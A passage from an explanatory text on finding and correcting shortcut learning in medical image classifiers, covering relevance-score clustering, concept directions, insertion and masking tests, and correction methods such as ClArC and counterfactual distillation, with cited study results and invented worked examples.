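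Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of everyday photographs and found that it recognised horses in four ways. In one cluster, it relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on a photographer's source tag, one for upright pictures and the other for wide ones. The method also showed that a second network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image borders. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this.

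*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method by scoring how cleanly the clusters separate, so people know which classes and clusters to inspect first.

### Grouping internal relevance scores

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works best when an artefact always appears in the same place. A ruler can lie at any angle on any side of a mole, so two heatmaps that both highlight a ruler may overlap very little.

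Relevance propagation also gives each channel in the network's inner layers a relevance score at each position. Keeping only the highest score per channel produces a list showing which learned patterns mattered, but not where they were. An auditor can cluster these lists the same way as heatmaps.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) compared clustering heatmaps with clustering internal scores on melanoma images. Some of the images contained rulers, and the researchers had added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the images. Clustering the heatmaps grouped the images with circles but not those with rulers, while clustering the internal scores grouped both.

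### Searching for unusual channels and directions

The internal scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each channel. An auditor can cluster the rows to group images, or the columns to group channels that the network uses on the same images. A group of channels far from the rest may respond to an artefact. To find out what a channel responds to, the auditor looks at the images for which it was most relevant. In the melanoma network, this search found channels that respond to rulers and to a bluish tint. A related method, DORA, compares channels by how strongly each responds to the images that most activate the others, and it found channels that respond to rulers and white hairs.

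A channel can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. They can find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied one to chest X-rays to study shortcuts in detecting collapsed lungs, and used AI agents to inspect the features. Each agent saw a row of films marked where one feature was strongest, and judged whether the marked structure was a misleading cue, such as a drain, an electrode or printed text. The marks can help an agent recognise a drain, but they do not show how much the classifier relies on it.

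### What the searches found and missed

Pahde and colleagues tried these searches on skin images, pictures from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some artefacts were already in the data, and the researchers added others, each only to samples from a single diagnosis. The table shows the results of clustering internal relevance scores in convolutional networks. "Outlying" means that the images or channels formed a group separate from the rest.

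| Data | Artefact | Images | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Ruler | Outlying | Outlying |
| Skin | Plaster | Outlying | Outlying |
| Skin | Ink | Outlying | Not reported |
| Skin | Black circle (added) | Outlying | Outlying |
| Gut | Insertion tube | Grouped, not outlying | Grouped, not outlying |
| Gut | Time stamp (added) | Outlying | Grouped, not outlying |
| Chest | Pacemaker | Outlying | Outlying |
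| Chest | Extra brightness (added) | Outlying | Missed |
| ECG | Constant signal in one lead (added) | Grouped, not outlying | Outlying |

The ECG result shows why a dominant artefact may not look unusual. The researchers had added the constant signal to half of the recordings from patients with thickened heart muscle. These recordings formed a group too large to stand apart from the rest.

Another method, prototypical concept-based explanations, avoids this problem by dividing a diagnosis into a few typical strategies and showing them all, including the common ones. One strategy relied on the constant signal and covered 50% of the test recordings, exactly the share that contained that signal. The method also revealed the insertion tubes and the extra brightness, but it did not clearly separate the pacemakers, which appeared under several strategies. It failed to reveal that a vision transformer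 trained on the gut images depended heavily on the time stamp. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when the researchers put the stamp on every test image.

An outlying cluster may also reflect medically valid reasoning. For example, some melanomas lack dark pigment, and a good model might recognise them by signs it seldom uses otherwise. Those images could form a small, separate cluster much like the one for plasters, so someone with medical knowledge has to examine the images.

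The reviewer also has to be able to see what the images in a cluster share. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images in which experts could see no sign of it. A cluster based on such a cue might look like an ordinary set of images.

Each search method can miss problems, so it makes sense to use more than one. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) examined networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. The images had been scaled so that all hands were about the same size, which made the lead "L" marking the left side look larger beside a small child's hand. The networks could therefore estimate age from the size of the letter. Clustering did not reveal this, but looking at what individual channels responded to did.

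### From a few examples to a labelled set

A suspicious cluster may contain only some of the images that have the artefact. To test or correct the model, developers usually need to know which other images have it too. Reveal2Revise, the cycle that the 2023 paper introduced, begins by revealing a suspected artefact, then labels and locates it before correcting and retesting the model. The 2025 paper describes the labelling as a loop between software and a person:

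1. Collect the examples already found and some images without the artefact.
2. Run the images through the network and record the activations at one layer. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights form the concept direction h.
3. Score every other image by the dot product of h and its activations a: s = h · a = Σₖ hₖaₖ.
4. Have a person check the highest-scoring images not yet labelled as having the artefact, and correct the labels.
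5. Refit h with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Suppose h is (0.8, −0.6). An image with activations (5, 1) scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, and one with activations (2, 3) scores 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the person would check the first image before the second.

Delzer and Bender explain that the images used to fit the direction h should usually share one diagnosis. If most images with a drain also show a collapsed lung, a direction fitted to all the images may partly represent the collapse.

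The choice of layer can matter a lot. In one chest X-ray network, the score separated films with pacemakers from the others with an AUROC of 0.70 at an early layer and 0.98 at a later one. Directions usually did better than single channels. At an early layer of another network, the best single channel for extra brightness scored 0.56, barely above chance, while a direction scored 1.0.

The human check is still necessary when the AUROC is high. At one layer, the score for time stamps had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. Average precision falls when false hits rank near the top, and these can easily outnumber the real ones when an artefact is rare. The check can also improve existing labels. Among the high-scoring images, Pahde and colleagues found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

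A direction that detects an artefact well may not match how the artefact changes the network's activations. Suppose channel 1 responds to rulers and brightness, and channel 2 only to brightness. A linear classifier can detect rulers by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, so its weights are (1, −1), even though rulers have no effect on channel 2. Another way to find a direction is to divide the covariance between the activations and the artefact labels by the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation of images with the artefact minus the average of images without it. If rulers are equally common in bright and dark images, the result points along (1, 0), which is the change a ruler causes. This second direction suits corrections that remove the artefact's direction from the network.

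### Locating the artefact in the image

The score s is the sum of the channels' contributions hₖaₖ. Relevance propagation can pass these contributions back to the pixels, as it does for a diagnosis, to produce a heatmap of the evidence for a ruler, whether or not the ruler affected the diagnosis. Researchers can keep only the values above a cut-off to get an outline, which they can use to remove the artefact.

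For time stamps on the gut images, 74% of the heatmap's relevance fell inside the stamp's true area at the best layer of one network, and the outline's intersection over union with that area was 0.65. For the black circle on skin images, the intersection over union never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge. Extra brightness affects the whole image, so there is no specific region to outline.

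### Stating a prediction that could fail

The search produces a hypothesis that the model relies on rulers to make its diagnosis. The hypothesis could be wrong because the heatmaps are unfaithful to the model, or because the model detects rulers but gives them little weight. Testing it requires a prediction that would turn out wrong if the hypothesis were false.

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, apply this standard to all explanations of medical models. They regard a heatmap as a measurement, and use "explanation" to mean a description in words that lets someone predict the model's output on new images.

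Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates the risk from bowel cancer using small patches of a tissue slide. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour and tumour growing into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers moved the patch slightly across a slide, so that it included more of one feature without editing the image, and observed how the score changed.

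| Feature entering the patch | Predicted change in risk | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Down | Up |
| Immune cells (lymphocytes) | Down | Up |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Up | Up |

The result for glands was common across slides, so the model might overestimate risk on a slide with little tumour and a lot of normal tissue. The result for immune cells was less consistent, since many other areas with immune cells received low scores. Moving the patch also removes tissue from the opposite side, so a single example cannot establish the cause.

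Schirris and colleagues then tested how well the whole explanation predicted the model's risk scores. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe 132 patches in words and use the explanation to guess whether each score was high or low. The guesses had an AUROC of 0.62 on all patches and 0.79 on the 29 with the most extreme scores. With an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels, the figures were 0.55 and 0.60. But a crude explanation, that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it, did about as well as the detailed one, at 0.62 and 0.77. The test gives no evidence that the extra detail was right, although sorting scores only into high and low may have been too coarse to show a benefit.

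### Inserting the artefact

An insertion test adds the suspected artefact to images that lack it and measures how the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag from the horse photographs onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

The comparison should include a control, like the random patches in the COVID-19 study, because pasting anything into an image may change the model's output. Suppose an auditor suspects that a skin classifier treats rulers as a sign of melanoma. She takes 200 images of benign moles without rulers and makes two copies of each. She pastes a ruler beside the mole on one copy and a plain strip of the same size in the same place on the other. Before running the classifier, she predicts that the ruler will raise its average probability of melanoma by at least 0.05 more than the strip does. The results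 (invented) are as follows.

| Version of the 200 images | Average probability of melanoma | Called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 8 |
| Plain strip | 0.15 | 12 |
| Ruler | 0.31 | 46 |

The ruler raised the probability by 0.19 and the strip by 0.03, so 0.16 of the increase is specific to the ruler. If the difference between an image's two copies has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the average difference is 0.20/√200, or about 0.014. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.13 to 0.19, well above the auditor's threshold. The ruler also caused 34 more false alarms than the strip. If the strip had raised the probability to 0.30, the test would have shown only that the classifier reacts to pasted objects.

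In the 2023 Reveal2Revise study, pasting ink into the test images lowered one skin-lesion network's accuracy from 80.1% to 71.8%. Plasters lowered it to 71.5% and rulers to 68.7%. The researchers warn that a pasted artefact may cover part of the lesion, which could account for some of these drops.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect. In the 2025 study, adding the constant signal to every ECG lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but raised the share of patients wrongly given a diagnosis of thickened heart muscle from 0% to 43%. An auditor should therefore check the results for the diagnosis associated with the artefact.

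The auditor can also compare a suspect model with one trained without the artefact. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained one model with a microscope border added to 40% of the melanoma images and another without the border. Its audit of the models' internal layers clearly distinguished the two.

A suspected cue may also be another disease. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add one abnormality at a time to normal chest X-rays, then measured the change in a classifier's predictions for other conditions. Those predictions changed in every model tested. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. This is weaker evidence than a test with a pasted ruler, because some conditions occur together and the generator may have drawn signs of more than one condition.

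### Removing or masking part of the image

If the model relies on an artefact, removing it should also change the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag from horse photographs. This greatly weakened the suspect classifier's prediction but had almost no effect on a network that relied on the horse itself.

An auditor with no particular artefact in mind can test a model on images with the anatomy removed. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), networks trained on full films scored an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out, but 0.47 when only the lungs were visible.

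This is not clear proof of a shortcut, because the fluid lies outside the lungs and may remain in the picture when the lungs are removed. When the researchers showed everything inside a rectangle around the lungs, the score was 0.91. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for pneumonia, where networks trained on films with that whole rectangle blacked out still scored 0.74. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in a sample of films without lungs, so the networks were probably using something other than the usual signs.

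Masking cannot expose a shortcut inside the region that clinicians use. Networks trained to detect glaucoma did little better than chance without the optic disc, as a sound model should. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two diagnoses, a network trained on discs alone separated the diagnoses perfectly. It had apparently learned to use the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

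### Comparing patients with and without the artefact

Inserting or removing an artefact shows how it affects the model's output. A subgroup test, such as the earlier comparison of collapsed lungs with and without drains, shows which patients the model fails. The test needs labels for both the diagnosis and the presence of the artefact, and the loop described above can help supply them. A performance gap between the groups does not prove that the artefact caused it, but the auditor can strengthen the evidence by comparing patients with collapses of similar size.

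The size of the smallest group limits how precisely a model's performance can be measured. If a model detects 20 of 40 untreated collapses, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 65%. Delzer and Bender found that automatic grouping also works poorly when one group is very small.

### Testing at another hospital

A drop in performance at another hospital does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on ChestX-ray14, the American collection, and the networks trained on full films scored between 0.56 and 0.72 for the five conditions. Networks trained on the lungs alone scored only 0.53 to 0.60, although their training images excluded the markers and devices outside the lungs. Differences in patients, equipment or labelling may have caused much of the drop.

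The outside data also have to differ in the relevant respect, as with the drain detector. The auditor could test the skin classifier on images from a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler. If the classifier treats rulers as a sign of melanoma, it should raise more false alarms there than at a similar clinic that uses no rulers.

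## Correcting the model

Once an experiment confirms that a model relies on a shortcut, developers can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. Which of these is practical depends largely on what clinicians can supply.

| Correction | What clinicians supply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the cases | Labels for the diagnosis and the artefact | The mix of training cases |
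| Penalising regions | Outlines of the artefact, or boxes around the disease | The goal of training |
| Correcting a concept direction | A yes or no for whether an image has the artefact | The internal activations, or the goal of training |
| Adding counterexamples | Judgements on altered images | The training images |
| Editing a curve | A medical opinion about one risk factor | One part of the finished model |

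### Removing, masking and rebalancing cases

The simplest correction is to discard every image that contains the artefact and train a new model on the rest, but this can remove much of the data. Rieger and colleagues used 19,372 benign images from the skin archive, about half of them with a coloured plaster, so discarding those would remove nearly 10,000 images. The new model would also be trained without any plasters, so its response to one in a clinic would be unpredictable.

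Masking keeps the case but hides the artefact, and the mask can itself become a shortcut. If developers cover every plaster with a grey rectangle, the rectangles appear only on benign images, and the model can learn that a rectangle means a harmless lesion. To prevent this, developers have to put similar rectangles on malignant images too. A mask may also hide signs of disease, because artefacts sometimes overlap the lesion. Masking achieves little if the rest of the image carries the same information, as the COVID-19 researchers found when they cropped out the text markers.

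Rebalancing changes how much each kind of case counts, without altering the images. It requires group labels, which record both the diagnosis and whether the artefact is present. Suppose the training films have the same make-up as the 1,000 in the invented drain example: 160 collapsed lungs with a drain, 40 without, 40 other films with a drain and 760 without. Taking 40 films from each group gives a balanced set of 160. In that set, half of the collapsed lungs and half of the other films have a drain, so the drain no longer helps to predict the diagnosis.

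Delzer and Bender describe two methods that use group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer on a balanced set like this one. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect both the disease and the artefact, and that the last layer only gives the artefact too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so the developers in this example would leave out 840 of their 1,000 films. A second artefact would split the four groups into eight, and some of these would be even smaller.

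The other method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), keeps all the cases. During training, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest error. But a large network can memorise the 40 untreated patients, which lowers its training error for that group even though it still misses new untreated patients.

Both methods need cases in every group. The archive has no malignant lesions with plasters to give more weight to, so neither method can correct the model's reliance on plasters.

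### Penalising the use of forbidden pixels

Developers can instead keep the data and change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded diagnoses. Their loss is

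L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual one, and it is large when the model gives the recorded diagnosis a low probability. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the recorded diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to k.

The middle term is new. Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j of image n is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The derivative measures how much the model's output changes when that pixel's value, xₙⱼ, changes slightly. Squaring it penalizes increases and decreases alike, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's parameters, θ, small.

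A model with two features shows the effect. Suppose it computes the log-odds of a collapsed lung (the logarithm of the probability of a collapse divided by the probability of no collapse) as

log-odds = lesion + 3 × drain + constant

where "lesion" measures the visible signs of collapse. If the expert forbids the drain and the penalty applies to the log-odds, the derivative for the drain is 3 and the penalty is 3² × λ = 9λ for each film. Reducing the drain's weight from 3 to 1 cuts the cost to λ. The lesion's weight carries no penalty, so training can increase it to make up for the lost accuracy. But the penalty becomes weak as the drain's weight approaches zero. At a weight of 0.1 it is only 0.01λ, so a little reliance on the drain may remain.

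Ross and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared derivative of the sum of the log-probabilities of all the diagnoses. With two diagnoses and a predicted probability p of collapse, the derivative for the drain becomes 3(1 − 2p). The penalty is therefore 5.76λ for a film with p = 0.9 and zero for one with p = 0.5, so it depends on the model's confidence as well as the drain's weight.

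They recommend choosing λ so that the first two terms are of similar size, and usually set it to 1,000. They penalised reliance on forbidden pixels instead of rewarding reliance on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant pixel's gradient should be.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea on breast-cancer records with added iris-flower measurements that also predicted the diagnosis. The network was right about 92% of the time, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test records. Penalising the network for relying on those measurements during training prevented the dependence. In another experiment, with tiny coloured images, the network switched from one rule to another when they marked the pixels it should not use in about 5% of the images. Marking only 50 images, or 0.2%, was enough if every small training batch included some of them. Clinicians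 may therefore not have to outline the artefact in every image.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows which pixels to forbid. Developers train a model, forbid the inputs with the largest gradients and train another model, which must learn a different rule. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses the model with the most sensible rule. On the tiny images, this recovered both rules the researchers had built in. A chest X-ray may contain many more usable patterns, and the expert can recognise a good rule only if the gradient maps show it.

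The approach relies on the gradient reflecting what the model uses. If a drain pushed the output so high that the output levelled off, the penalty would miss it, as a gradient map would. Penalizing the use of a drain's pixels also discourages the model from using the lung tissue visible behind the drain.

### Penalising reliance on plasters

Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, a method that splits the model's score into the contribution of a chosen region and the contribution of everything else. For each skin image with a plaster, they penalised any contribution from the plaster. Unlike a gradient, this contribution includes the effect of pixels acting together. Penalising it also takes less memory than penalising a gradient, which requires computing the gradient of a gradient.

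Software located the plasters, so clinicians did not need to outline them. It divided each image into patches of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from typical light skin. But the same rule could mistake darker skin for a plaster.

The table shows results on test images without plasters, averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions the model detected with the share of its positive results that were correct.

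| Training | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Images with plasters removed | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The new penalty did best, but removing the images achieved more than half of the gain in F1. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from trying many settings.

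The test also left out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion beside a plaster, because the archive has none. Heatmaps made after the correction showed the model giving less weight to the plasters, which suggests it would do better on such a lesion. Pasting plasters onto malignant test images would have tested this directly.

### Training with radiologists' boxes

Forbidding a model to use a region requires someone to know about the artefact. An alternative is to have radiologists mark the disease and penalise the model for relying on anything else. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) did this with 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists have drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They used 12,000 for training, 1,500 for choosing among versions of each model and 1,500 for testing.

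One film can show several abnormalities in different places. If the penalty accepted any box on the film, the model could earn credit for using a region of fluid to detect an enlarged heart. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality that is present and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality:

1. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the values of at least 0.5.
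2. Add up the values outside the boxes and divide by the total. If the map keeps values of 1.0 and 0.8 inside a box and 0.7 outside, the penalty is 0.7/2.5 = 0.28.
3. Average the penalties for each abnormality, then average across abnormalities, so that common ones do not dominate.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen weight α and add it to the usual loss.

The penalty does not require the map to fill the box. A box around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue, and a model that had to highlight the whole box would learn to use that tissue too.

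They trained one convolutional network (EfficientNet-B1) and three transformers, each with α set to 0 and to ten values from 0.1 to 1. The table compares no guidance (α = 0) with the strongest guidance (α = 1). The share inside the boxes is an average over 1,561 combinations of a test film and an abnormality.

| Network | Share of attribution inside boxes, unguided | Guided | F1, unguided | Guided |
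|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The maps moved much closer to the boxes, and most of the change came at the lowest weight, 0.1. Diagnostic performance changed much less and fell slightly for one network. Each configuration was trained only once, so the small differences in F1 could be due to chance.

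Better maps do not prove that the networks stopped using shortcuts. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to score them, and they caution that better scores do not establish the maps' faithfulness. A network can reduce this penalty and still use a shortcut. Each position in Grad-CAM's coarse grid can draw on a large part of the film, so the network could carry information about a drain into a position over the diseased lung. The map would then highlight the lung while the answer still depended on the drain. The study does not include an insertion test with drains, which could show whether this happened.

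The penalty applies only to abnormalities that are present, so it does not directly discourage the network from raising a false alarm on a healthy lung with a drain. It also does not discourage the network from using a drain that lies inside the box for a collapsed lung. Guidance helped least with small findings, such as thickening of the lung's lining, whose boxes can be much smaller than one position in the grid. With Swin-B, some of the highlighting for an enlarged heart fell on the black padding that software had added around the film.

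### Removing a direction inside the network

Penalties on regions cannot correct a fault that has no specific location in the image, such as a scanner's brightness. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that correct the network's internal activations instead, using the concept direction for the artefact. Developers can compute this direction from images labelled only for whether they contain the artefact, so nobody has to outline it.

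Projective ClArC removes the component of the activations along that direction and replaces it with the average for clean images, those without the artefact. If a is an image's activations, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1 and z is the average activation of clean images, the corrected activations are

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Suppose a is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), so only the second channel responds to the artefact. The component of a along v is 4. If the average for clean images is 1, the correction subtracts 4 from the second channel and adds 1, which gives (3, 1). The later layers then receive much the same input whether or not the image contains a ruler. Using the clean average instead of zero keeps the activations close to those the later layers received in training.

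Developers can insert this calculation into a trained network as an extra layer, without retraining. If they retrain, Delzer and Bender advise updating only the layers after the inserted one. Otherwise, the earlier layers could start to represent the artefact along another direction, which the correction would not affect.

Augmentative ClArC does the opposite and gives every image the artefact's average component. Every image then appears to contain the artefact, so the artefact no longer separates the diagnoses. This version always requires retraining the model, because the original model would give every image the diagnosis it associates with the artefact.

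Right Reason ClArC leaves the activations as they are and penalises the model's sensitivity to the direction:

penalty = λ(v · g)²

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. If g is (1, 3) and v is again (0, 1), their dot product is 3 and the penalty is 9λ, the same as for the drain in the two-feature model. Retraining then reduces the effect of direction v on the score.

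Developers can apply this penalty to some diagnoses and not others. That would be useful for a model that reports both abnormal limbs and new fractures, since a metal plate is a shortcut only for detecting new fractures. Projective ClArC cannot target one diagnosis alone because it changes the activations before the network scores either.

### How well the corrections worked

Pahde and colleagues tested these methods and Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty on networks with planted artefacts. They measured accuracy on clean test images, then again after adding the artefact to every image, whatever its diagnosis. An uncorrected network that relies on the artefact does badly on the second test. The table gives their results for skin images, where the artefact was a black circle planted in 20% of the melanomas. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

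| Correction | VGG16, clean | VGG16, circle | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, circle | ViT, clean | ViT, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 25% | 87% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| Gradient penalty | 82% | 73% | 84% | 51% | 77% | 59% |
| Right Reason ClArC | 82% | 64% | 86% | 76% | 81% | 31% |
| Projective ClArC | 42% | 58% | 82% | 59% | 81% | 30% |

No method was best for every network. The gradient penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy in VGG16, while Right Reason ClArC did in ResNet50. Right Reason ClArC raised accuracy on gut images with a planted time stamp from 67% to 95% in VGG16 and from 62% to 96% in ResNet50.

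The internal methods could also correct a model's reliance on extra brightness in chest X-rays, which can't be outlined as a region. Right Reason ClArC raised accuracy on brightened films from 53% to 82% in VGG16 and from 44% to 79% in ResNet50, without lowering it on ordinary films. When the constant signal was present in the electrocardiograms, the uncorrected network wrongly reported thickened heart muscle in 43% of patients. Right Reason ClArC cut that share to 9% and Projective ClArC to 2%, but the gradient penalty cut it only to 32%.

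Pahde and colleagues report success with all three kinds of network, but their figures do not support this for the internal methods in the transformer. Right Reason ClArC raised the transformer's accuracy from 27% to only 31% on skin images with the circle, and accuracy stayed at 42% on stamped gut images. The penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle's direction from 1.47 to 0.00, as intended, so a correction can eliminate the quantity it penalises and still leave most of the shortcut in place. The network probably still had access to the circle along other directions, or through larger changes than a gradient can measure.

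The gradient penalty needs outlines of the artefact. Pahde and colleagues also tried outlines that software had drawn from the concept direction. In VGG16, these worked almost as well as the true outlines, with 70% to 73% accuracy on images with the circle. The software had marked little more than the circle's edge, but the network relied mainly on that edge, so penalising its use may have been enough. In ResNet50, the automatic outlines did worse, with 43% to 44% accuracy against 51% for the true ones.

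Choosing λ is difficult in practice. Too small a value has no effect, and too large a value damages the model. The best values for Right Reason ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, depending on the network and the data, so developers cannot simply reuse a value that worked elsewhere. They have to try many values and compare the results on images that contain the artefact, from patients with and without the disease.

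### Damage to valid features

In VGG16, Projective ClArC cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, on clean gut images from 97% to 78%, and on ordinary chest X-rays from 83% to 77%. These images had no planted artefact, so the correction must have removed something useful.

This happens when the artefact's direction overlaps with that of a real sign of disease. In the example with activations (3, 4), suppose the first channel responds only to irregular pigment, a valid sign of melanoma. If the computed direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the component along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Replacing this component with a clean average of 1 changes the activations to (0.6, 0.8). The first channel falls from 3 to 0.6, so the correction removes most of the pigment signal along with the artefact.

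The direction may be wrong because developers computed it from images with different diagnoses, but the network itself may also represent different features in overlapping ways. Pahde and colleagues suggest that a skin classifier may do this with the colours of a lesion and the patient's natural skin tone. Correcting for skin tone could then weaken the model's response to dangerous pigment, even if developers chose the examples carefully. Trying a different layer of the network may help.

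A variant called reactive Projective ClArC applies the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the image appears to contain the artefact. In VGG16, this kept accuracy on clean skin images at 84%, but accuracy on images with the circle was only 59%, about the same as with the ordinary version. For patients whose images contain the artefact, the correction still removes valid features. If the network misses the artefact, the shortcut remains active.

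Even a perfect direction would not guarantee good results without retraining, because removing the artefact's component takes away a source of evidence without training the network to use a better one. Pahde and colleagues give this as the reason for Projective ClArC's poor accuracy on skin images with the circle. Similarly, if a model detects little besides drains, it will not learn to recognise a collapsed lung just because the drains are removed from its activations.

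### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation generates the missing cases by altering images, and it needs no outlines, group labels or prior knowledge of the artefact. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) call the faulty model the student and whoever judges the altered images the teacher.

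1. An image generator alters each training image until the student changes its answer.
2. The teacher compares the original with the altered version and decides whether the medically relevant feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with the original diagnosis.
4. The student trains again on the enlarged set.
5. Developers can repeat the process, because the new student may rely on another shortcut.

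Suppose the student is the drain detector and the original film shows a collapsed lung with a drain. The generator erases the drain, and the student changes its answer to "no collapsed lung". A radiologist sees that the lung is still collapsed, so the edited film goes into the training set labelled as a collapsed lung without a drain. The model used to miss patients like this. If the generator had reinflated the lung instead, the student's new answer would have been correct, and the image would not have revealed a fault.

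The method can even create images for a group that has no real cases. For example, a generator could put a plaster next to a melanoma although the archive has no such image, but only if it had learned to draw a plaster without also making the lesion look harmless.

Bender and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for recognising cancer. They selected 1,000 images so that the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and hospital group and averaged the four results. The method raised this average from 55.3%, barely above chance, to 78.7%.

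They also used 1,507 images of rat ovaries, where the task is to tell resting egg follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger, so a network can do well by measuring size instead. After the correction, average accuracy across the four combinations of type and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The generator had previously changed the student's answer by making the follicle larger or smaller. It now did so by changing the inner cells, which is good evidence that the student had learned a better rule.

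For the tissue images, the teacher was another model rather than a pathologist. The researchers had trained it on data without the artificial link between hospital and diagnosis, and a hospital with such a model would have little need to correct the faulty one. They tried a human teacher only on simple images of squares, where the human helped, but less than a model teacher did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the student's accuracy to chance. A clinician's mistakes could therefore harm the student, especially if the generator makes changes that are hard to see.

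Judging the pairs would also take time, about 25 hours for 1,000 pairs at the pace of the dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit. Making a single decision about each pair should be quicker than listing every difference, but the number of pairs grows with the number of diagnoses and repetitions.

The method depends just as much on the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with each of three others, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, no better than the uncorrected model's 55.3%. The gain was also smaller for classifiers that started from UNI, a large pathology foundation model. A simple classifier built on UNI's output improved from 70.6% to 75.2%.

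### Editing a risk curve

Some models let a clinician correct the fault by hand. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records is one of these. An additive model gives each risk factor its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Changing one curve doesn't alter the others, and the doctor can calculate the effect on any patient. In the invented pneumonia example, 10% of patients without asthma died, compared with 5% of asthmatics, who received intensive care. If the groups are otherwise alike, the constant and the other curves give a patient log-odds of −2.20, or a 10% risk of death. Asthma contributes −0.75, which lowers the risk to 5%.

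A doctor who recognises the pattern as misleading can set asthma's contribution to 0, and the model then gives asthmatics a risk of 10%. That is still too low, because in the example 20% of them would die without intensive care. The correct contribution would be +0.81. The doctor cannot estimate this number from the records, because almost every asthmatic in them received intensive care, and must instead rely on other research or their own judgement.

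The doctor can also change only part of a curve. Suppose the predicted risk rises with heart rate up to 120 beats a minute and then drops, because the hospital sends patients above that rate to intensive care. The doctor can replace the drop with a line that continues upwards and keep the rest of the curve.

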